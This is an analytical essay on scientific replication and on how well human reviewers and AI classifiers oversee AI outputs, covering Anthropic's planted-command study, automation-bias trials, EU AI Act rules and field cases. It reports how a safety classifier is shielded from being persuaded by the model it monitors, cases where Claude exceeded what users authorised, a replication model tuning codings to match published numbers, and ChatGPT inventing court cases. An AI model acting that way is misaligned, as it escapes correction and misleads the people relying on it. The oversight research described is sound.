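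The latest results come from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences (2026)*, researchers tried to repeat findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. They had their plans reviewed in advance and used much larger samples than the original studies. They got a significant result in the same direction as the original for 49% of the papers. The median correlation was .25 at first and .10 in the repeats.

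Part of that drop comes from repeating only significant findings. The median original study had 206 participants, and in a study of that size a correlation must be at least about .14 to be significant. If the true correlation is .10, every such study that finds a significant effect in the right direction will overestimate the correlation.

A failed replication doesn't prove that there is no effect, either. The repeats had a median power of 99.6%, but only to detect effects as large as the originals had reported. With 545 participants, the median for the repeats, a true correlation of .10 would give a significant result about 65% of the time. Some of the failed replications may therefore have missed real effects that are much smaller than published. The success rate also depends on how replication is defined. The team tried 13 definitions and got rates from 29% to 75%. *Investigating the replicability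 of preclinical cancer biology*, the report on the cancer experiments, concedes that after dozens of replications, its authors definitively understood "precisely zero" of the original findings.

SCORE also tested whether outsiders could repeat the original analysis on the original data. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. Researchers attempted to reproduce 143 papers, with these results:

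| What the outsiders had to work with | Approximately the same result | Precisely the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Original data and code | 91% | 77% |
| Data they had to rebuild from public sources | 38% | 11% |
| All 143 papers | 74% | 54% |

Authors who share everything may also be more careful, so we can't attribute the higher rates entirely to sharing. In a separate exercise, at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data from each of 100 papers, each choosing how to do so. About 74% of these analyses led to the original conclusion, but only 34% gave nearly the same effect size.

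### Whether psychology has improved

The SCORE team found no significant change in replication rates between 2009 and 2018. With 164 papers, the team could easily have missed a change, and many of the reforms came late in that period or after it.

For later years, the best evidence is indirect. *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?*, which found stronger p values across psychology, covers articles up to 2024. Its author, Bogdan, gives more detail in the Association for Psychological Science's *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*. The median sample in social psychology was around 80 to 100 people for much of the decade to 2014 and has since risen to about 250. Samples in other areas have grown by 50–100%. Leading journals used to publish weaker results than other journals, on average, and now publish stronger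 ones.

Larger samples could produce smaller p values even if researchers were no more honest than before. Suppose a study compares two equal groups whose true difference is 0.4 standard deviations. With 90 people in total, its power is about 47%, and around half of the significant results will have p values between .01 and .05. With 250 people, the power is 88%, and only about a fifth of the significant results will. Less p-hacking would also reduce the number of p values just below .05, so we can't use Bogdan's figures to separate the two causes.

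Bigger samples are hard to fake as an empty gesture because researchers have to recruit the people. But p values are not replications, and Bogdan also points out that researchers never make some preregistrations public and have been slow to adopt many open-science practices.

### Replication with language models

Repeating a published analysis takes a long time and does little for a researcher's career. Kubota, Yakura and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science*, automated much of the work. They give a language model a published article and a codebook explaining the variables in the article's data. The model describes what each table should contain and writes code to produce it. After a program runs the code on the data, the model scores from 0 to 100 how closely the result matches the published table. If the score is below 95, the model gets a list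 of the differences and tries again, up to 100 times.

They tested this with GPT-5.2 on a 1996 sociology article about the kinds of music Americans dislike, which used data from a public survey. The best attempts scored 74, 63 and 85 on the three tables and 95 on the one figure. In the first table, for example, the article's coefficient for education is −0.322, from 787 people, and the system got −0.332 from 758 people. The whole exercise cost about $55. Two students with research experience spent about 45 hours on the same task, and the system did better than them on two tables and the figure.

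The system could compare its results with the published numbers after every attempt, which weakens the check. When an article is ambiguous, the model can try different ways of coding a variable until the numbers agree, which is much like p-hacking. For instance, the music article doesn't explain how to identify Hispanic respondents, so the model had to guess. On its third attempt at the first table, a bad guess left 37 people in one analysis. The students also worried about forcing their choices to fit the published results.

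Kubota and colleagues argue that a match found by trial and error is still useful, because it shows what the article left unexplained. But it is poor evidence that the original analysis was right. A better design would have the model fix its analysis before it sees the published results, as preregistration requires of researchers.

Language models have made it easy to rerun a standard analysis of public data and list where the numbers differ. This would help with many papers, but not with most of those in SCORE's sample, because nobody could obtain their data. People still have to decide whether a discrepancy matters, whether the data are genuine and whether the survey questions measure what the author claims. They also have to collect new data to find out whether a result holds beyond the original participants.

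Models have been less reliable at finding conceptual mistakes. Kubota and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Brodeur and colleagues that compared human teams, AI-assisted teams and AI-led teams. The AI-led teams were substantially worse at spotting errors in code and data, especially when the code ran properly but handled the data in a way that made no sense. Newer models may have narrowed that gap. In SCORE, three automated methods also did not consistently predict which findings would replicate, while groups of people were right about three quarters of the time. SCORE began in 2019, so this result may not apply to current language models.

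Kubota and colleagues suggest that journals could run such a system during peer review so that reviewers can concentrate on a paper's substance. That will help if reviewers read the list of discrepancies and ask authors to explain them. If editors only look for a score above 95, authors will have a reason to write for a high score, and Klonsky's objection to badges will apply here too.

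## Experiments that plant errors in AI outputs

In an approval log, a missed error looks like any other approval, so researchers plant known errors in AI outputs and count how many the reviewers catch.

Planted errors work best when nobody would dispute that they are errors. For *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers judged the risk of 125 actions by AI agents and agreed only moderately. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. If a tester plants an action that half of experts would allow, someone who approves it may simply tolerate more risk. Anthropic avoided this problem by planting only clearly dangerous commands, but people would probably catch fewer subtle ones.

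### A dangerous command among the permission prompts

Anthropic hired its 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

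Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic ran the same commands through the classifier in its auto mode, an AI model that decides whether an action can go ahead, and the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89%). Testers blocked just 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), so at these rates a person who checks after the classifier adds almost no protection.

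Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the timing of the swap. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

The background section's formula shows what these rates would mean in use. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and that users approve 97% of all prompts, as they do in Claude Code. The table also assumes that the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of safe commands, the rate that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives for an earlier version.

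| Out of 100,000 commands, 100 of them dangerous | Dangerous commands approved | Approval rate | Dangerous share of what was approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who catch 17% (early in a session) | 83 | 97% | 0.086% |
| Users who catch 13.6% (average) | 86 | 97% | 0.089% |
| Users who catch 5% (after 50 prompts) | 95 | 97% | 0.098% |
| Classifier that catches 89% | 11 | 99.5% | 0.011% |

The classifier would approve more commands than the average user but let through about an eighth as many dangerous ones. The users would reject 3,000 commands, nearly all of them safe. After 50 prompts, they would reject 5% of dangerous commands and 3% of safe ones, which isn't much better than rejecting at random. These figures combine real users' approval rate with the testers' catch rates, because Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers blocked.

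The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. A developer whose files are at risk may read more carefully, but so may a tester who knows that somebody is watching. It's therefore hard to say which way the setting biased the result.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 13.6% has two possible explanations. Perhaps one tester in seven would stop almost any dangerous command, in which case a company could test its staff and give the job to those people. Or perhaps every tester would stop about one dangerous command in seven, in which case no one would be better at the job than anyone else.

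Anthropic also had a product to justify, since it published the study in the announcement that made auto mode the default. Its article doesn't list the planted commands. If they came from categories the classifier has rules against, the comparison favoured the classifier. This matters less for the human result, since anyone who reads a clearly dangerous command has a fair chance of noticing it.

In a harder test described in Anthropic's earlier post, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

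Users know better than any classifier what they meant, but testers who aren't working on their own projects have little chance to use that advantage. In the same post, Anthropic described auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". The August study measured what paid testers did with routine prompts and didn't test that kind of review.

### Wrong advice to doctors and puzzle solvers

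*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and were free to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

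Three doctors then scored the answers without knowing who had received the errors. They considered the possible diagnoses each participant listed, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Scores averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% interval 8 to 20). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the planted errors.

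If the errors did no harm in the three cases with sound advice, the whole loss came from the other three. The first-choice diagnosis would then have been right in about 62% of the cases with a planted error. So these doctors probably reached the right diagnosis despite the error more often than not, and did far better than Anthropic's testers.

The trial can't show whether the training helped, because everyone had it. It also had no group that worked without AI. Doctors in the group with errors got three wrong recommendations in place of correct ones, and they might have scored 73% with no advice.

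Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that misleading information from any source would also harm diagnosis. If so, the trial shows that bad advice harms diagnosis, but it doesn't show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking. To show this bias, Qazi et al. would have needed a group that got the same wrong advice from a colleague or a textbook.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) had already made that comparison in *Do as AI say*. They showed 265 doctors, 138 of them radiologists, eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice that was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice made the doctors much less accurate under either label. The label had no detectable effect on accuracy, though it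 may have had some. The estimated effect of wrong advice was at least six times as large as that of the label.

The critics therefore seem to be right that doctors don't defer to machines in particular. But a hospital that relies on doctors to catch an AI system's mistakes still has a problem, because about 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong. The radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI system, yet it influenced their diagnoses just as much. Making doctors more suspicious of AI therefore might not change their diagnoses.

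*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) included a group without AI, which the Pakistani trial lacked. In three preregistered experiments, 1,372 people worked on puzzles with an intuitive but wrong answer. Some worked alone, and others could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

In the first experiment, people with the chatbot did 25 percentage points better than people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points worse when it was wrong. Some of them must have adopted a wrong answer to a puzzle they would have solved alone. Consulting the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. According to an Ars Technica article quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, participants accepted the chatbot's faulty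 reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time.

### What written reasons do to a reviewer

Anthropic built its classifier so that it couldn't see Claude's explanations, to prevent Claude from persuading it to approve a bad action. In tests, the classifier had done worse when it could read Claude's messages and tool outputs. Human reviewers, however, often get an explanation, and regulators tend to ask for one.

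In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), from Harvard Business School and other institutions, tested how such explanations affect people. They asked 72 experts and 156 community screeners to assess 48 entries in a global health competition run by MIT Solve, an entrepreneurship programme, and decide which should go through to the next round. The screeners made some decisions without AI, some with a pass or fail recommendation from GPT-4, and some with a recommendation and a written rationale. Each screener worked under two of these three conditions, chosen at random.

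With either kind of AI help, screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry. On subjective criteria, they followed GPT-4's recommendation 12 points more often when it came with a rationale. On objective criteria, such as verifiable facts about an entry, the rationale made no significant difference. Experts responded in much the same way as everyone else.

The researchers also tracked mouse clicks. Screeners who clicked more when GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective grounds were more likely to overrule it, especially when they had a rationale to read. Reading closely may have made them sceptical, but they may equally have disagreed already and clicked around for reasons to overrule GPT-4.

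In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,002 screening decisions. They found that both kinds of AI help led to better screening than no help, but that rationales added nothing to quality. They measured quality by comparing the screeners' decisions with those of an independent expert panel, not by planting errors, and experts can be wrong about which inventions deserve a chance.

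A 2026 version is less favourable to rationales. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes its finding that recommendations alone improved decisions but those with narrative explanations did not. Screeners who read rationales rejected more entries that the panel would have kept. The versions differ on whether a recommendation with a rationale leads to better decisions than no AI at all, but in both, adding rationales increased agreement with the AI without improving decisions.

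Explanations can improve decisions overall and still weaken the check. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions with advice that was right in 73% of cases. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The average effect was

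0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ +3.3 points

A hospital that mainly wants accurate diagnoses would keep these explanations, but one that relies on the doctor to catch the AI's mistakes has a good reason to remove them, or at least to withhold them until the doctor has made a diagnosis. People can also find an explanation convincing without agreeing with the AI more often. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Martens and colleagues in which general users found a written narrative more convincing than a technical explanation alone in about nine cases out of ten. With one type of technical explanation, the narratives also tended to improve users' understanding of the AI, but they didn't affect whether users agreed with its decisions.

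### Three causes of a missed error

Reviewers can miss an error because they don't look, because they look but can't recognise it, or because they have good reason to trust a source that is usually right. Most of these experiments can't tell the causes apart. It helps to split the catch rate in two:

catch rate = share of faulty items examined × share of examined faults recognised

Anthropic's 13.6% catch rate could come from testers who examined 15% of the dangerous commands and recognised about 90% of those, or from testers who examined 90% and recognised about 15% of those. Training testers to recognise every dangerous command they examined would raise the catch rate to 15% in the first case and 90% in the second.

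The drop from 17% to 5% suggests that many testers weren't looking, since people don't forget what a dangerous command looks like within one session. Developers report similar habits on real projects. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or reading a file, without close review.

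Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't, so ignorance of the risks doesn't explain the lack of review. Perhaps the developers who use agents most hear about more incidents and also get more approval prompts.

Paying people for correct answers can make them check AI outputs more carefully. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants could earn a bonus for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that they rejected 42% of the faulty answers, compared with 20% without the bonus and feedback. Many participants evidently could have spotted the fault but hadn't tried. However, the feedback also taught them that the chatbot was often wrong, so part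 of the improvement may have come from a justified loss of trust.

Skill mattered a great deal in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard breast-imaging scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

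| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was correct, beginners did almost as well as experienced radiologists. If the system were right 99% of the time, the two groups' overall accuracy would differ by less than three points, and a hospital could easily conclude that beginners were good enough to supervise it. The cause of the difference between the groups isn't certain, because experienced radiologists may also trust their own judgement more and examine the image more closely.

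Sometimes a reviewer's skill can't help because the reviewer isn't given the necessary information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving AI agents and users' files, and linked 31 of them to approval prompts that showed a command but not its effect. Even an expert can't tell what "python3 setup.py" will do without opening the script.

Reviewers can also study plenty of evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues. An AI system wrongly classified patients with a made-up disease as highly or barely sensitive to a treatment, and recommended more doses for the "highly sensitive" ones. The treatment worked equally well for both groups in one experiment and for neither in the other. Doctors saw these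 outcomes but still judged the treatment in line with the AI's labels.

A diligent doctor could also make this mistake, which DHInsights calls "professional laziness". Suppose 60% of patients recover with or without treatment. A doctor treats 40 of 50 patients labelled "sensitive" and 10 of 50 labelled "insensitive", and sees 24 treated patients recover in the first group and 6 in the second. The treatment seems to suit the "sensitive" patients, even though untreated patients recover just as often. The doctor acted on the wrong labels and so produced evidence that appears to confirm them. More effort won't fix this unless the doctor knows to compare treated with untreated patients in each group.

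People can also miss an error because they sensibly decided not to check. At the rates in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to the chatbot raises average accuracy as long as the chatbot is right more than 37.5% of the time. In most people's experience, chatbots are right much more often than that.

Suppose it takes 20 seconds to read a command properly and one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A developer who reads them all spends about five and a half hours for each dangerous command found. If a typical accident takes an hour to repair, approving commands without reading them is the better use of time. If an accident could wipe out a company's customer database, reading them is plainly worth the time, but the loss may fall on someone other than the developer.

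As AI systems improve, reviewers have to read more output to find each error. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous, the developer has to read for 56 hours to find one. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research concluding that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as errors become rarer. Some organisations might rationally prefer a less reliable system because it keeps reviewers attentive.

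Researchers plant errors far more often than a good system makes them, so experiments can make reasonable trust look like gullibility. The advice was wrong in three of six cases in the Pakistani trial, 12 of 40 in the mammogram study and two of eight in the X-ray study. Someone used to a system that is right 99 times in 100 will do badly until they notice that the advice is wrong more often. But a high error rate also gives participants more chances to notice this, so reviewers at work, who rarely see an error, could do worse than these doctors.

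A few additions to Anthropic's design would help separate the causes. After each session, the vendor could show testers their last twenty commands, tell them that one was dangerous and ask them to find it. Testers who had approved the command but could now pick it out hadn't been looking properly, while those who still couldn't find it lacked the skill or the information. The vendor could also vary how often dangerous commands appeared and how much testers were fined for approving one. Testers who trusted the system for good reasons should read more as either increased, while those who clicked out of habit should change their behavior little.

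## Records of human review in working AI systems

Employers seldom plant errors in the AI outputs their staff review, so they rarely know what share of errors the reviewers catch. Reviewers do leave records of how many items they handled, how often they disagreed with the system and occasionally how long they took. These records are messier than experimental data, but they come from people whose decisions had consequences.

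### What the law asks of a reviewer

*Article 14* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's current text, requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Suppliers must also help overseers keep in mind that they may end up "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output.

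A supplier could arguably meet that last duty with a paragraph in the manual. Awareness may not help much. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment already thought less of advice labelled as AI, yet it swayed them as much as other advice did. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the focus on suppliers doesn't adequately address causes of the bias in a system's design and the setting where it is used. It also finds the awareness duty hard to enforce.

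The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In practice, according to an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart can identify reviewers and their managers, but it doesn't record how many faulty outputs the reviewers stop.

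Neither article states what share of errors the reviewers caught. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess whether oversight is effective. Inspectors can check that a stop button works much more easily than whether somebody would press it at the right moment.

The strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each would catch half of the false matches, together they will catch 75% if they work independently, but only 50% if the second trusts the first. National or EU lawmakers can waive this rule for police, border and asylum authorities where they consider it disproportionate.

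Companies don't have to comply with any of this yet. The duties for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit scoring were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment delayed them to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028.

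The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, suggests a more demanding standard in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The document, which isn't a legal interpretation, counts oversight as meaningful only if the reviewer improves the decisions. Following work by Sterz and colleagues, it lists four conditions for effective oversight. Reviewers need a way to intervene, the information to judge a decision, the freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. A manager can arrange the first three, but can't tell whether the reviewer improved the decisions without knowing which ones were wrong.

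Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveys 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents, and argues that such requirements can do harm. Some policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, which gives agencies a reason to add a person who signs everything. Others leave the final decision to an official's discretion. The most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight, but none of them defines it.

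In Green's view, most research suggests that people can't reliably do what human oversight policies require of them. The promise of a human check makes politicians and the public more willing to accept a doubtful system. When the system does harm, the blame falls on the frontline employee who was supposed to prevent it instead of on the people who bought or built the system.

One of Green's examples is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk, at sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias in the scores, so it required a list of known concerns to accompany them and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld the sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score that never changes a sentence is useless, yet the court also praised such scores for improving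 decisions.

The Wisconsin case is good evidence that the promise of oversight helped a doubtful system gain approval. It is harder to show that oversight adds no safety, and Green generalises from experiments and a limited number of agencies. He would keep human review, but he wants agencies to publish evidence that it works and get public approval before they adopt an algorithm.

Some official guidance uses a low rate of disagreement with the system to identify empty reviews. Green objects that people often make decisions worse when they override algorithms. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and two reviewers each override 50, a rate of 5%. The first corrects 45 mistakes but reverses 5 correct recommendations, so 10 decisions end up wrong. The second overrides at random, and about 95 decisions end up wrong, nearly twice as many as with no reviewer.

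### Prompts, plans and standing permissions in Claude Code

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents to them.

This suggests that Claude Code's users don't approve everything out of habit. They may reasonably focus on plans more than on permission prompts. A plan describes work in ordinary language before it starts, and one decision about it may determine what happens for the next hour. A permission prompt interrupts work already under way, often with a command that takes some effort to read.

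But the contrast doesn't prove that users neglect the prompts. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands were unsatisfactory, a perfect reviewer would reject them at these same rates. People can also reject a plan because they would have done the job differently, and a user who rejects two plans in five for that reason might still approve one that would delete a database. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the same people made both kinds of decision, and those who ask for plans may be more careful than average.

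Many users have reduced the number of approval prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. It treats the second kind of rule as practically the same as the first, since a Python program can also delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

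The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that people still see. If sessions were equally long and standing rules let through half the commands in sessions with prompts, users would see about 38 of every 100 commands and reject one.

Someone who turns off the permission prompts has knowingly given up the check and presumably isn't reassured by it. False reassurance is a greater danger for other people, such as a manager who knows that the tool asks for permission but not that half the team has turned the prompts off.

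In an earlier post, Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93%. The rise to 97% might mean that users became more careless, that Claude proposed fewer unwanted commands, or that Anthropic counted differently.

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded these sessions. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those where the automatic filter decided. These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged sessions with the filter 2.6 times as often as sessions with manual approval, the overall rates of harm would be equal. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

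### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Developers usually submit a change to shared code as a *pull request*, which a colleague reads before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and they did so in ten months.

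The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The requests were longer too, with the median rising from 35 changed lines to 61. Applying the reported shares to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened:

| What a pull request received | Before, out of 100 | Afterwards, out of 310 |
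|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, even though the share they commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. Automated reviewers made up much of the difference, reviewing 84% of pull requests, up from 19%.

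A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it and found nothing wrong. Reviewers approved half of all pull requests without comment before AI wrote much of the code. But reviewers with twice as many requests, each of them longer, would have needed far more time to read them equally well. He and colleagues had no record of how long reviewers spent reading.

Reviewers apparently didn't go easier on code because AI had written it. A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. Those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review, received 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to decision. The company attached the labels itself, perhaps more often to some kinds of change than others.

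Pull requests that did get a written human comment remained slow. Before the surge, one in ten took more than about 63 hours from first commit to completion. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Across all the company's pull requests, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell in early 2026, because so many no longer waited for a written human review.

The known errors didn't increase in proportion. Reverts, in which developers undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. The human reviews may never have caught much, so losing them did little harm, or the automated reviewers may have caught the same faults. The damage may also not show up in reverts, which miss security holes, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

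This was one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools and a target everyone knew about. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often someone other than the author formally reviewed a pull request in public GitHub projects that develop AI. The rate stayed at around 80% from early 2024 to mid-2026 for pull requests without traces of AI, and was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with such traces.

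That gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, so it seems to come from a few very productive people rather than a general habit of accepting AI code without review. Among the most heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so much of the difference between them and other contributors predates their AI agents.

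Some companies have deliberately dropped human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Other developers insist that a person must remain accountable for every change. StrongDM's policy may be reckless or sensible, depending on how good its automatic tests are, but nobody there will trust code because a colleague approved it when too tired to check it properly.

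### Officials who could overrule the computer

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a simple scoring program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) describes how staff interviewed applicants at a computer and entered their answers into the program, which gave each entry between 0 and 8 points. The total decided the profile. People in the third profile could apply for very little help. According to an article from HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, 33% of the unemployed were in that group.

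Staff could change the result but accepted it in 99.4% of cases. In an official evaluation, 44% of them called the program useless for their daily work, so they can't all have trusted it that much. The EDPS cites heavy workloads, poor training and unclear rules on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A warning about automation bias would have been little help to an employee whose manager forbade overrides.

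The 99.4% figure probably overstates how much staff deferred to the program. GISWatch reports that many of them treated the computer's decision as final, but others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted it to suit the applicant. An interviewer could adjust it by choosing different answers to questions such as the one about the main obstacle to finding work, which had 22 possible answers. If an interviewer picked an answer to get the profile they wanted, the log would record the result as accepted without change.

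No one seems to have counted how many profiles were wrong. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that the law behind the profiling was unconstitutional, and the government stopped the profiling the following year. Digital rights campaigners and the human rights commissioner had brought the problem to the court. The staff who were supposed to supervise the program case by case had not stopped it.

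Spanish police use a program called VioGén to assess the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. An outside audit found that officers followed the program's recommendation in 95% of cases. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, this could reflect justified trust or a lack of independent judgement. It is impossible to tell which from the override rate without knowing what happened to the victims whose risk the program had underestimated.

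Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which police judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Suppose 20 of every 100 matches were correct and officers believed 60 of them. Even if those 60 included all 20 correct matches, the officers would have accepted 40 of the 80 false ones. They would have overruled the system in 40% of cases, far more often than the Polish job centres did, and still caught at most half of its mistakes.

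Judges in several parts of the United States have also frequently overridden algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, which led to more people in detention. Green considers this a harmful use of discretion. Someone who gives more weight to public safety might defend some of those decisions, since a judge may have information about a defendant that the program lacks.

Employers can also make careful review impractical. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' declared income with their tax records and sent debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the EDPS, investigations found that many processed them without proper review because policies and performance targets rewarded quantity over accuracy.

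### Insurance claims in 1.2 seconds

In 2023, the American news organisation ProPublica reported that the health insurer Cigna used a system that compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments the company would pay for. When the two didn't match, a company doctor signed the denial. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

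At 1.2 seconds per claim, the doctors' reviews add up to about 100 hours of work. One minute per claim would have taken 5,000 hours, and even a minute is hardly enough to open a patient's file, so the doctors weren't judging whether patients had needed the treatment. Cigna disputed the report and said the system helped speed up payment for routine procedures. Most of the denials may have been correct under the policies, because a simple matching rule can be accurate, but even then the doctor's signature added only the appearance of a medical decision.

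A California law in force since January 2025 requires a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional to make decisions about medical necessity, so that insurers can't leave them to an algorithm. Cigna's denials already had a doctor's signature before the law, so signatures alone can't show whether it has changed anything. A regulator who wants to know will have to ask for the time spent on each claim, and preferably have independent doctors reassess a sample of the denials.

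### Invented citations in court

In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law and the facts. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research and got several court decisions that didn't exist. A colleague signed the filing without reading the cases it cited. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases, and the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

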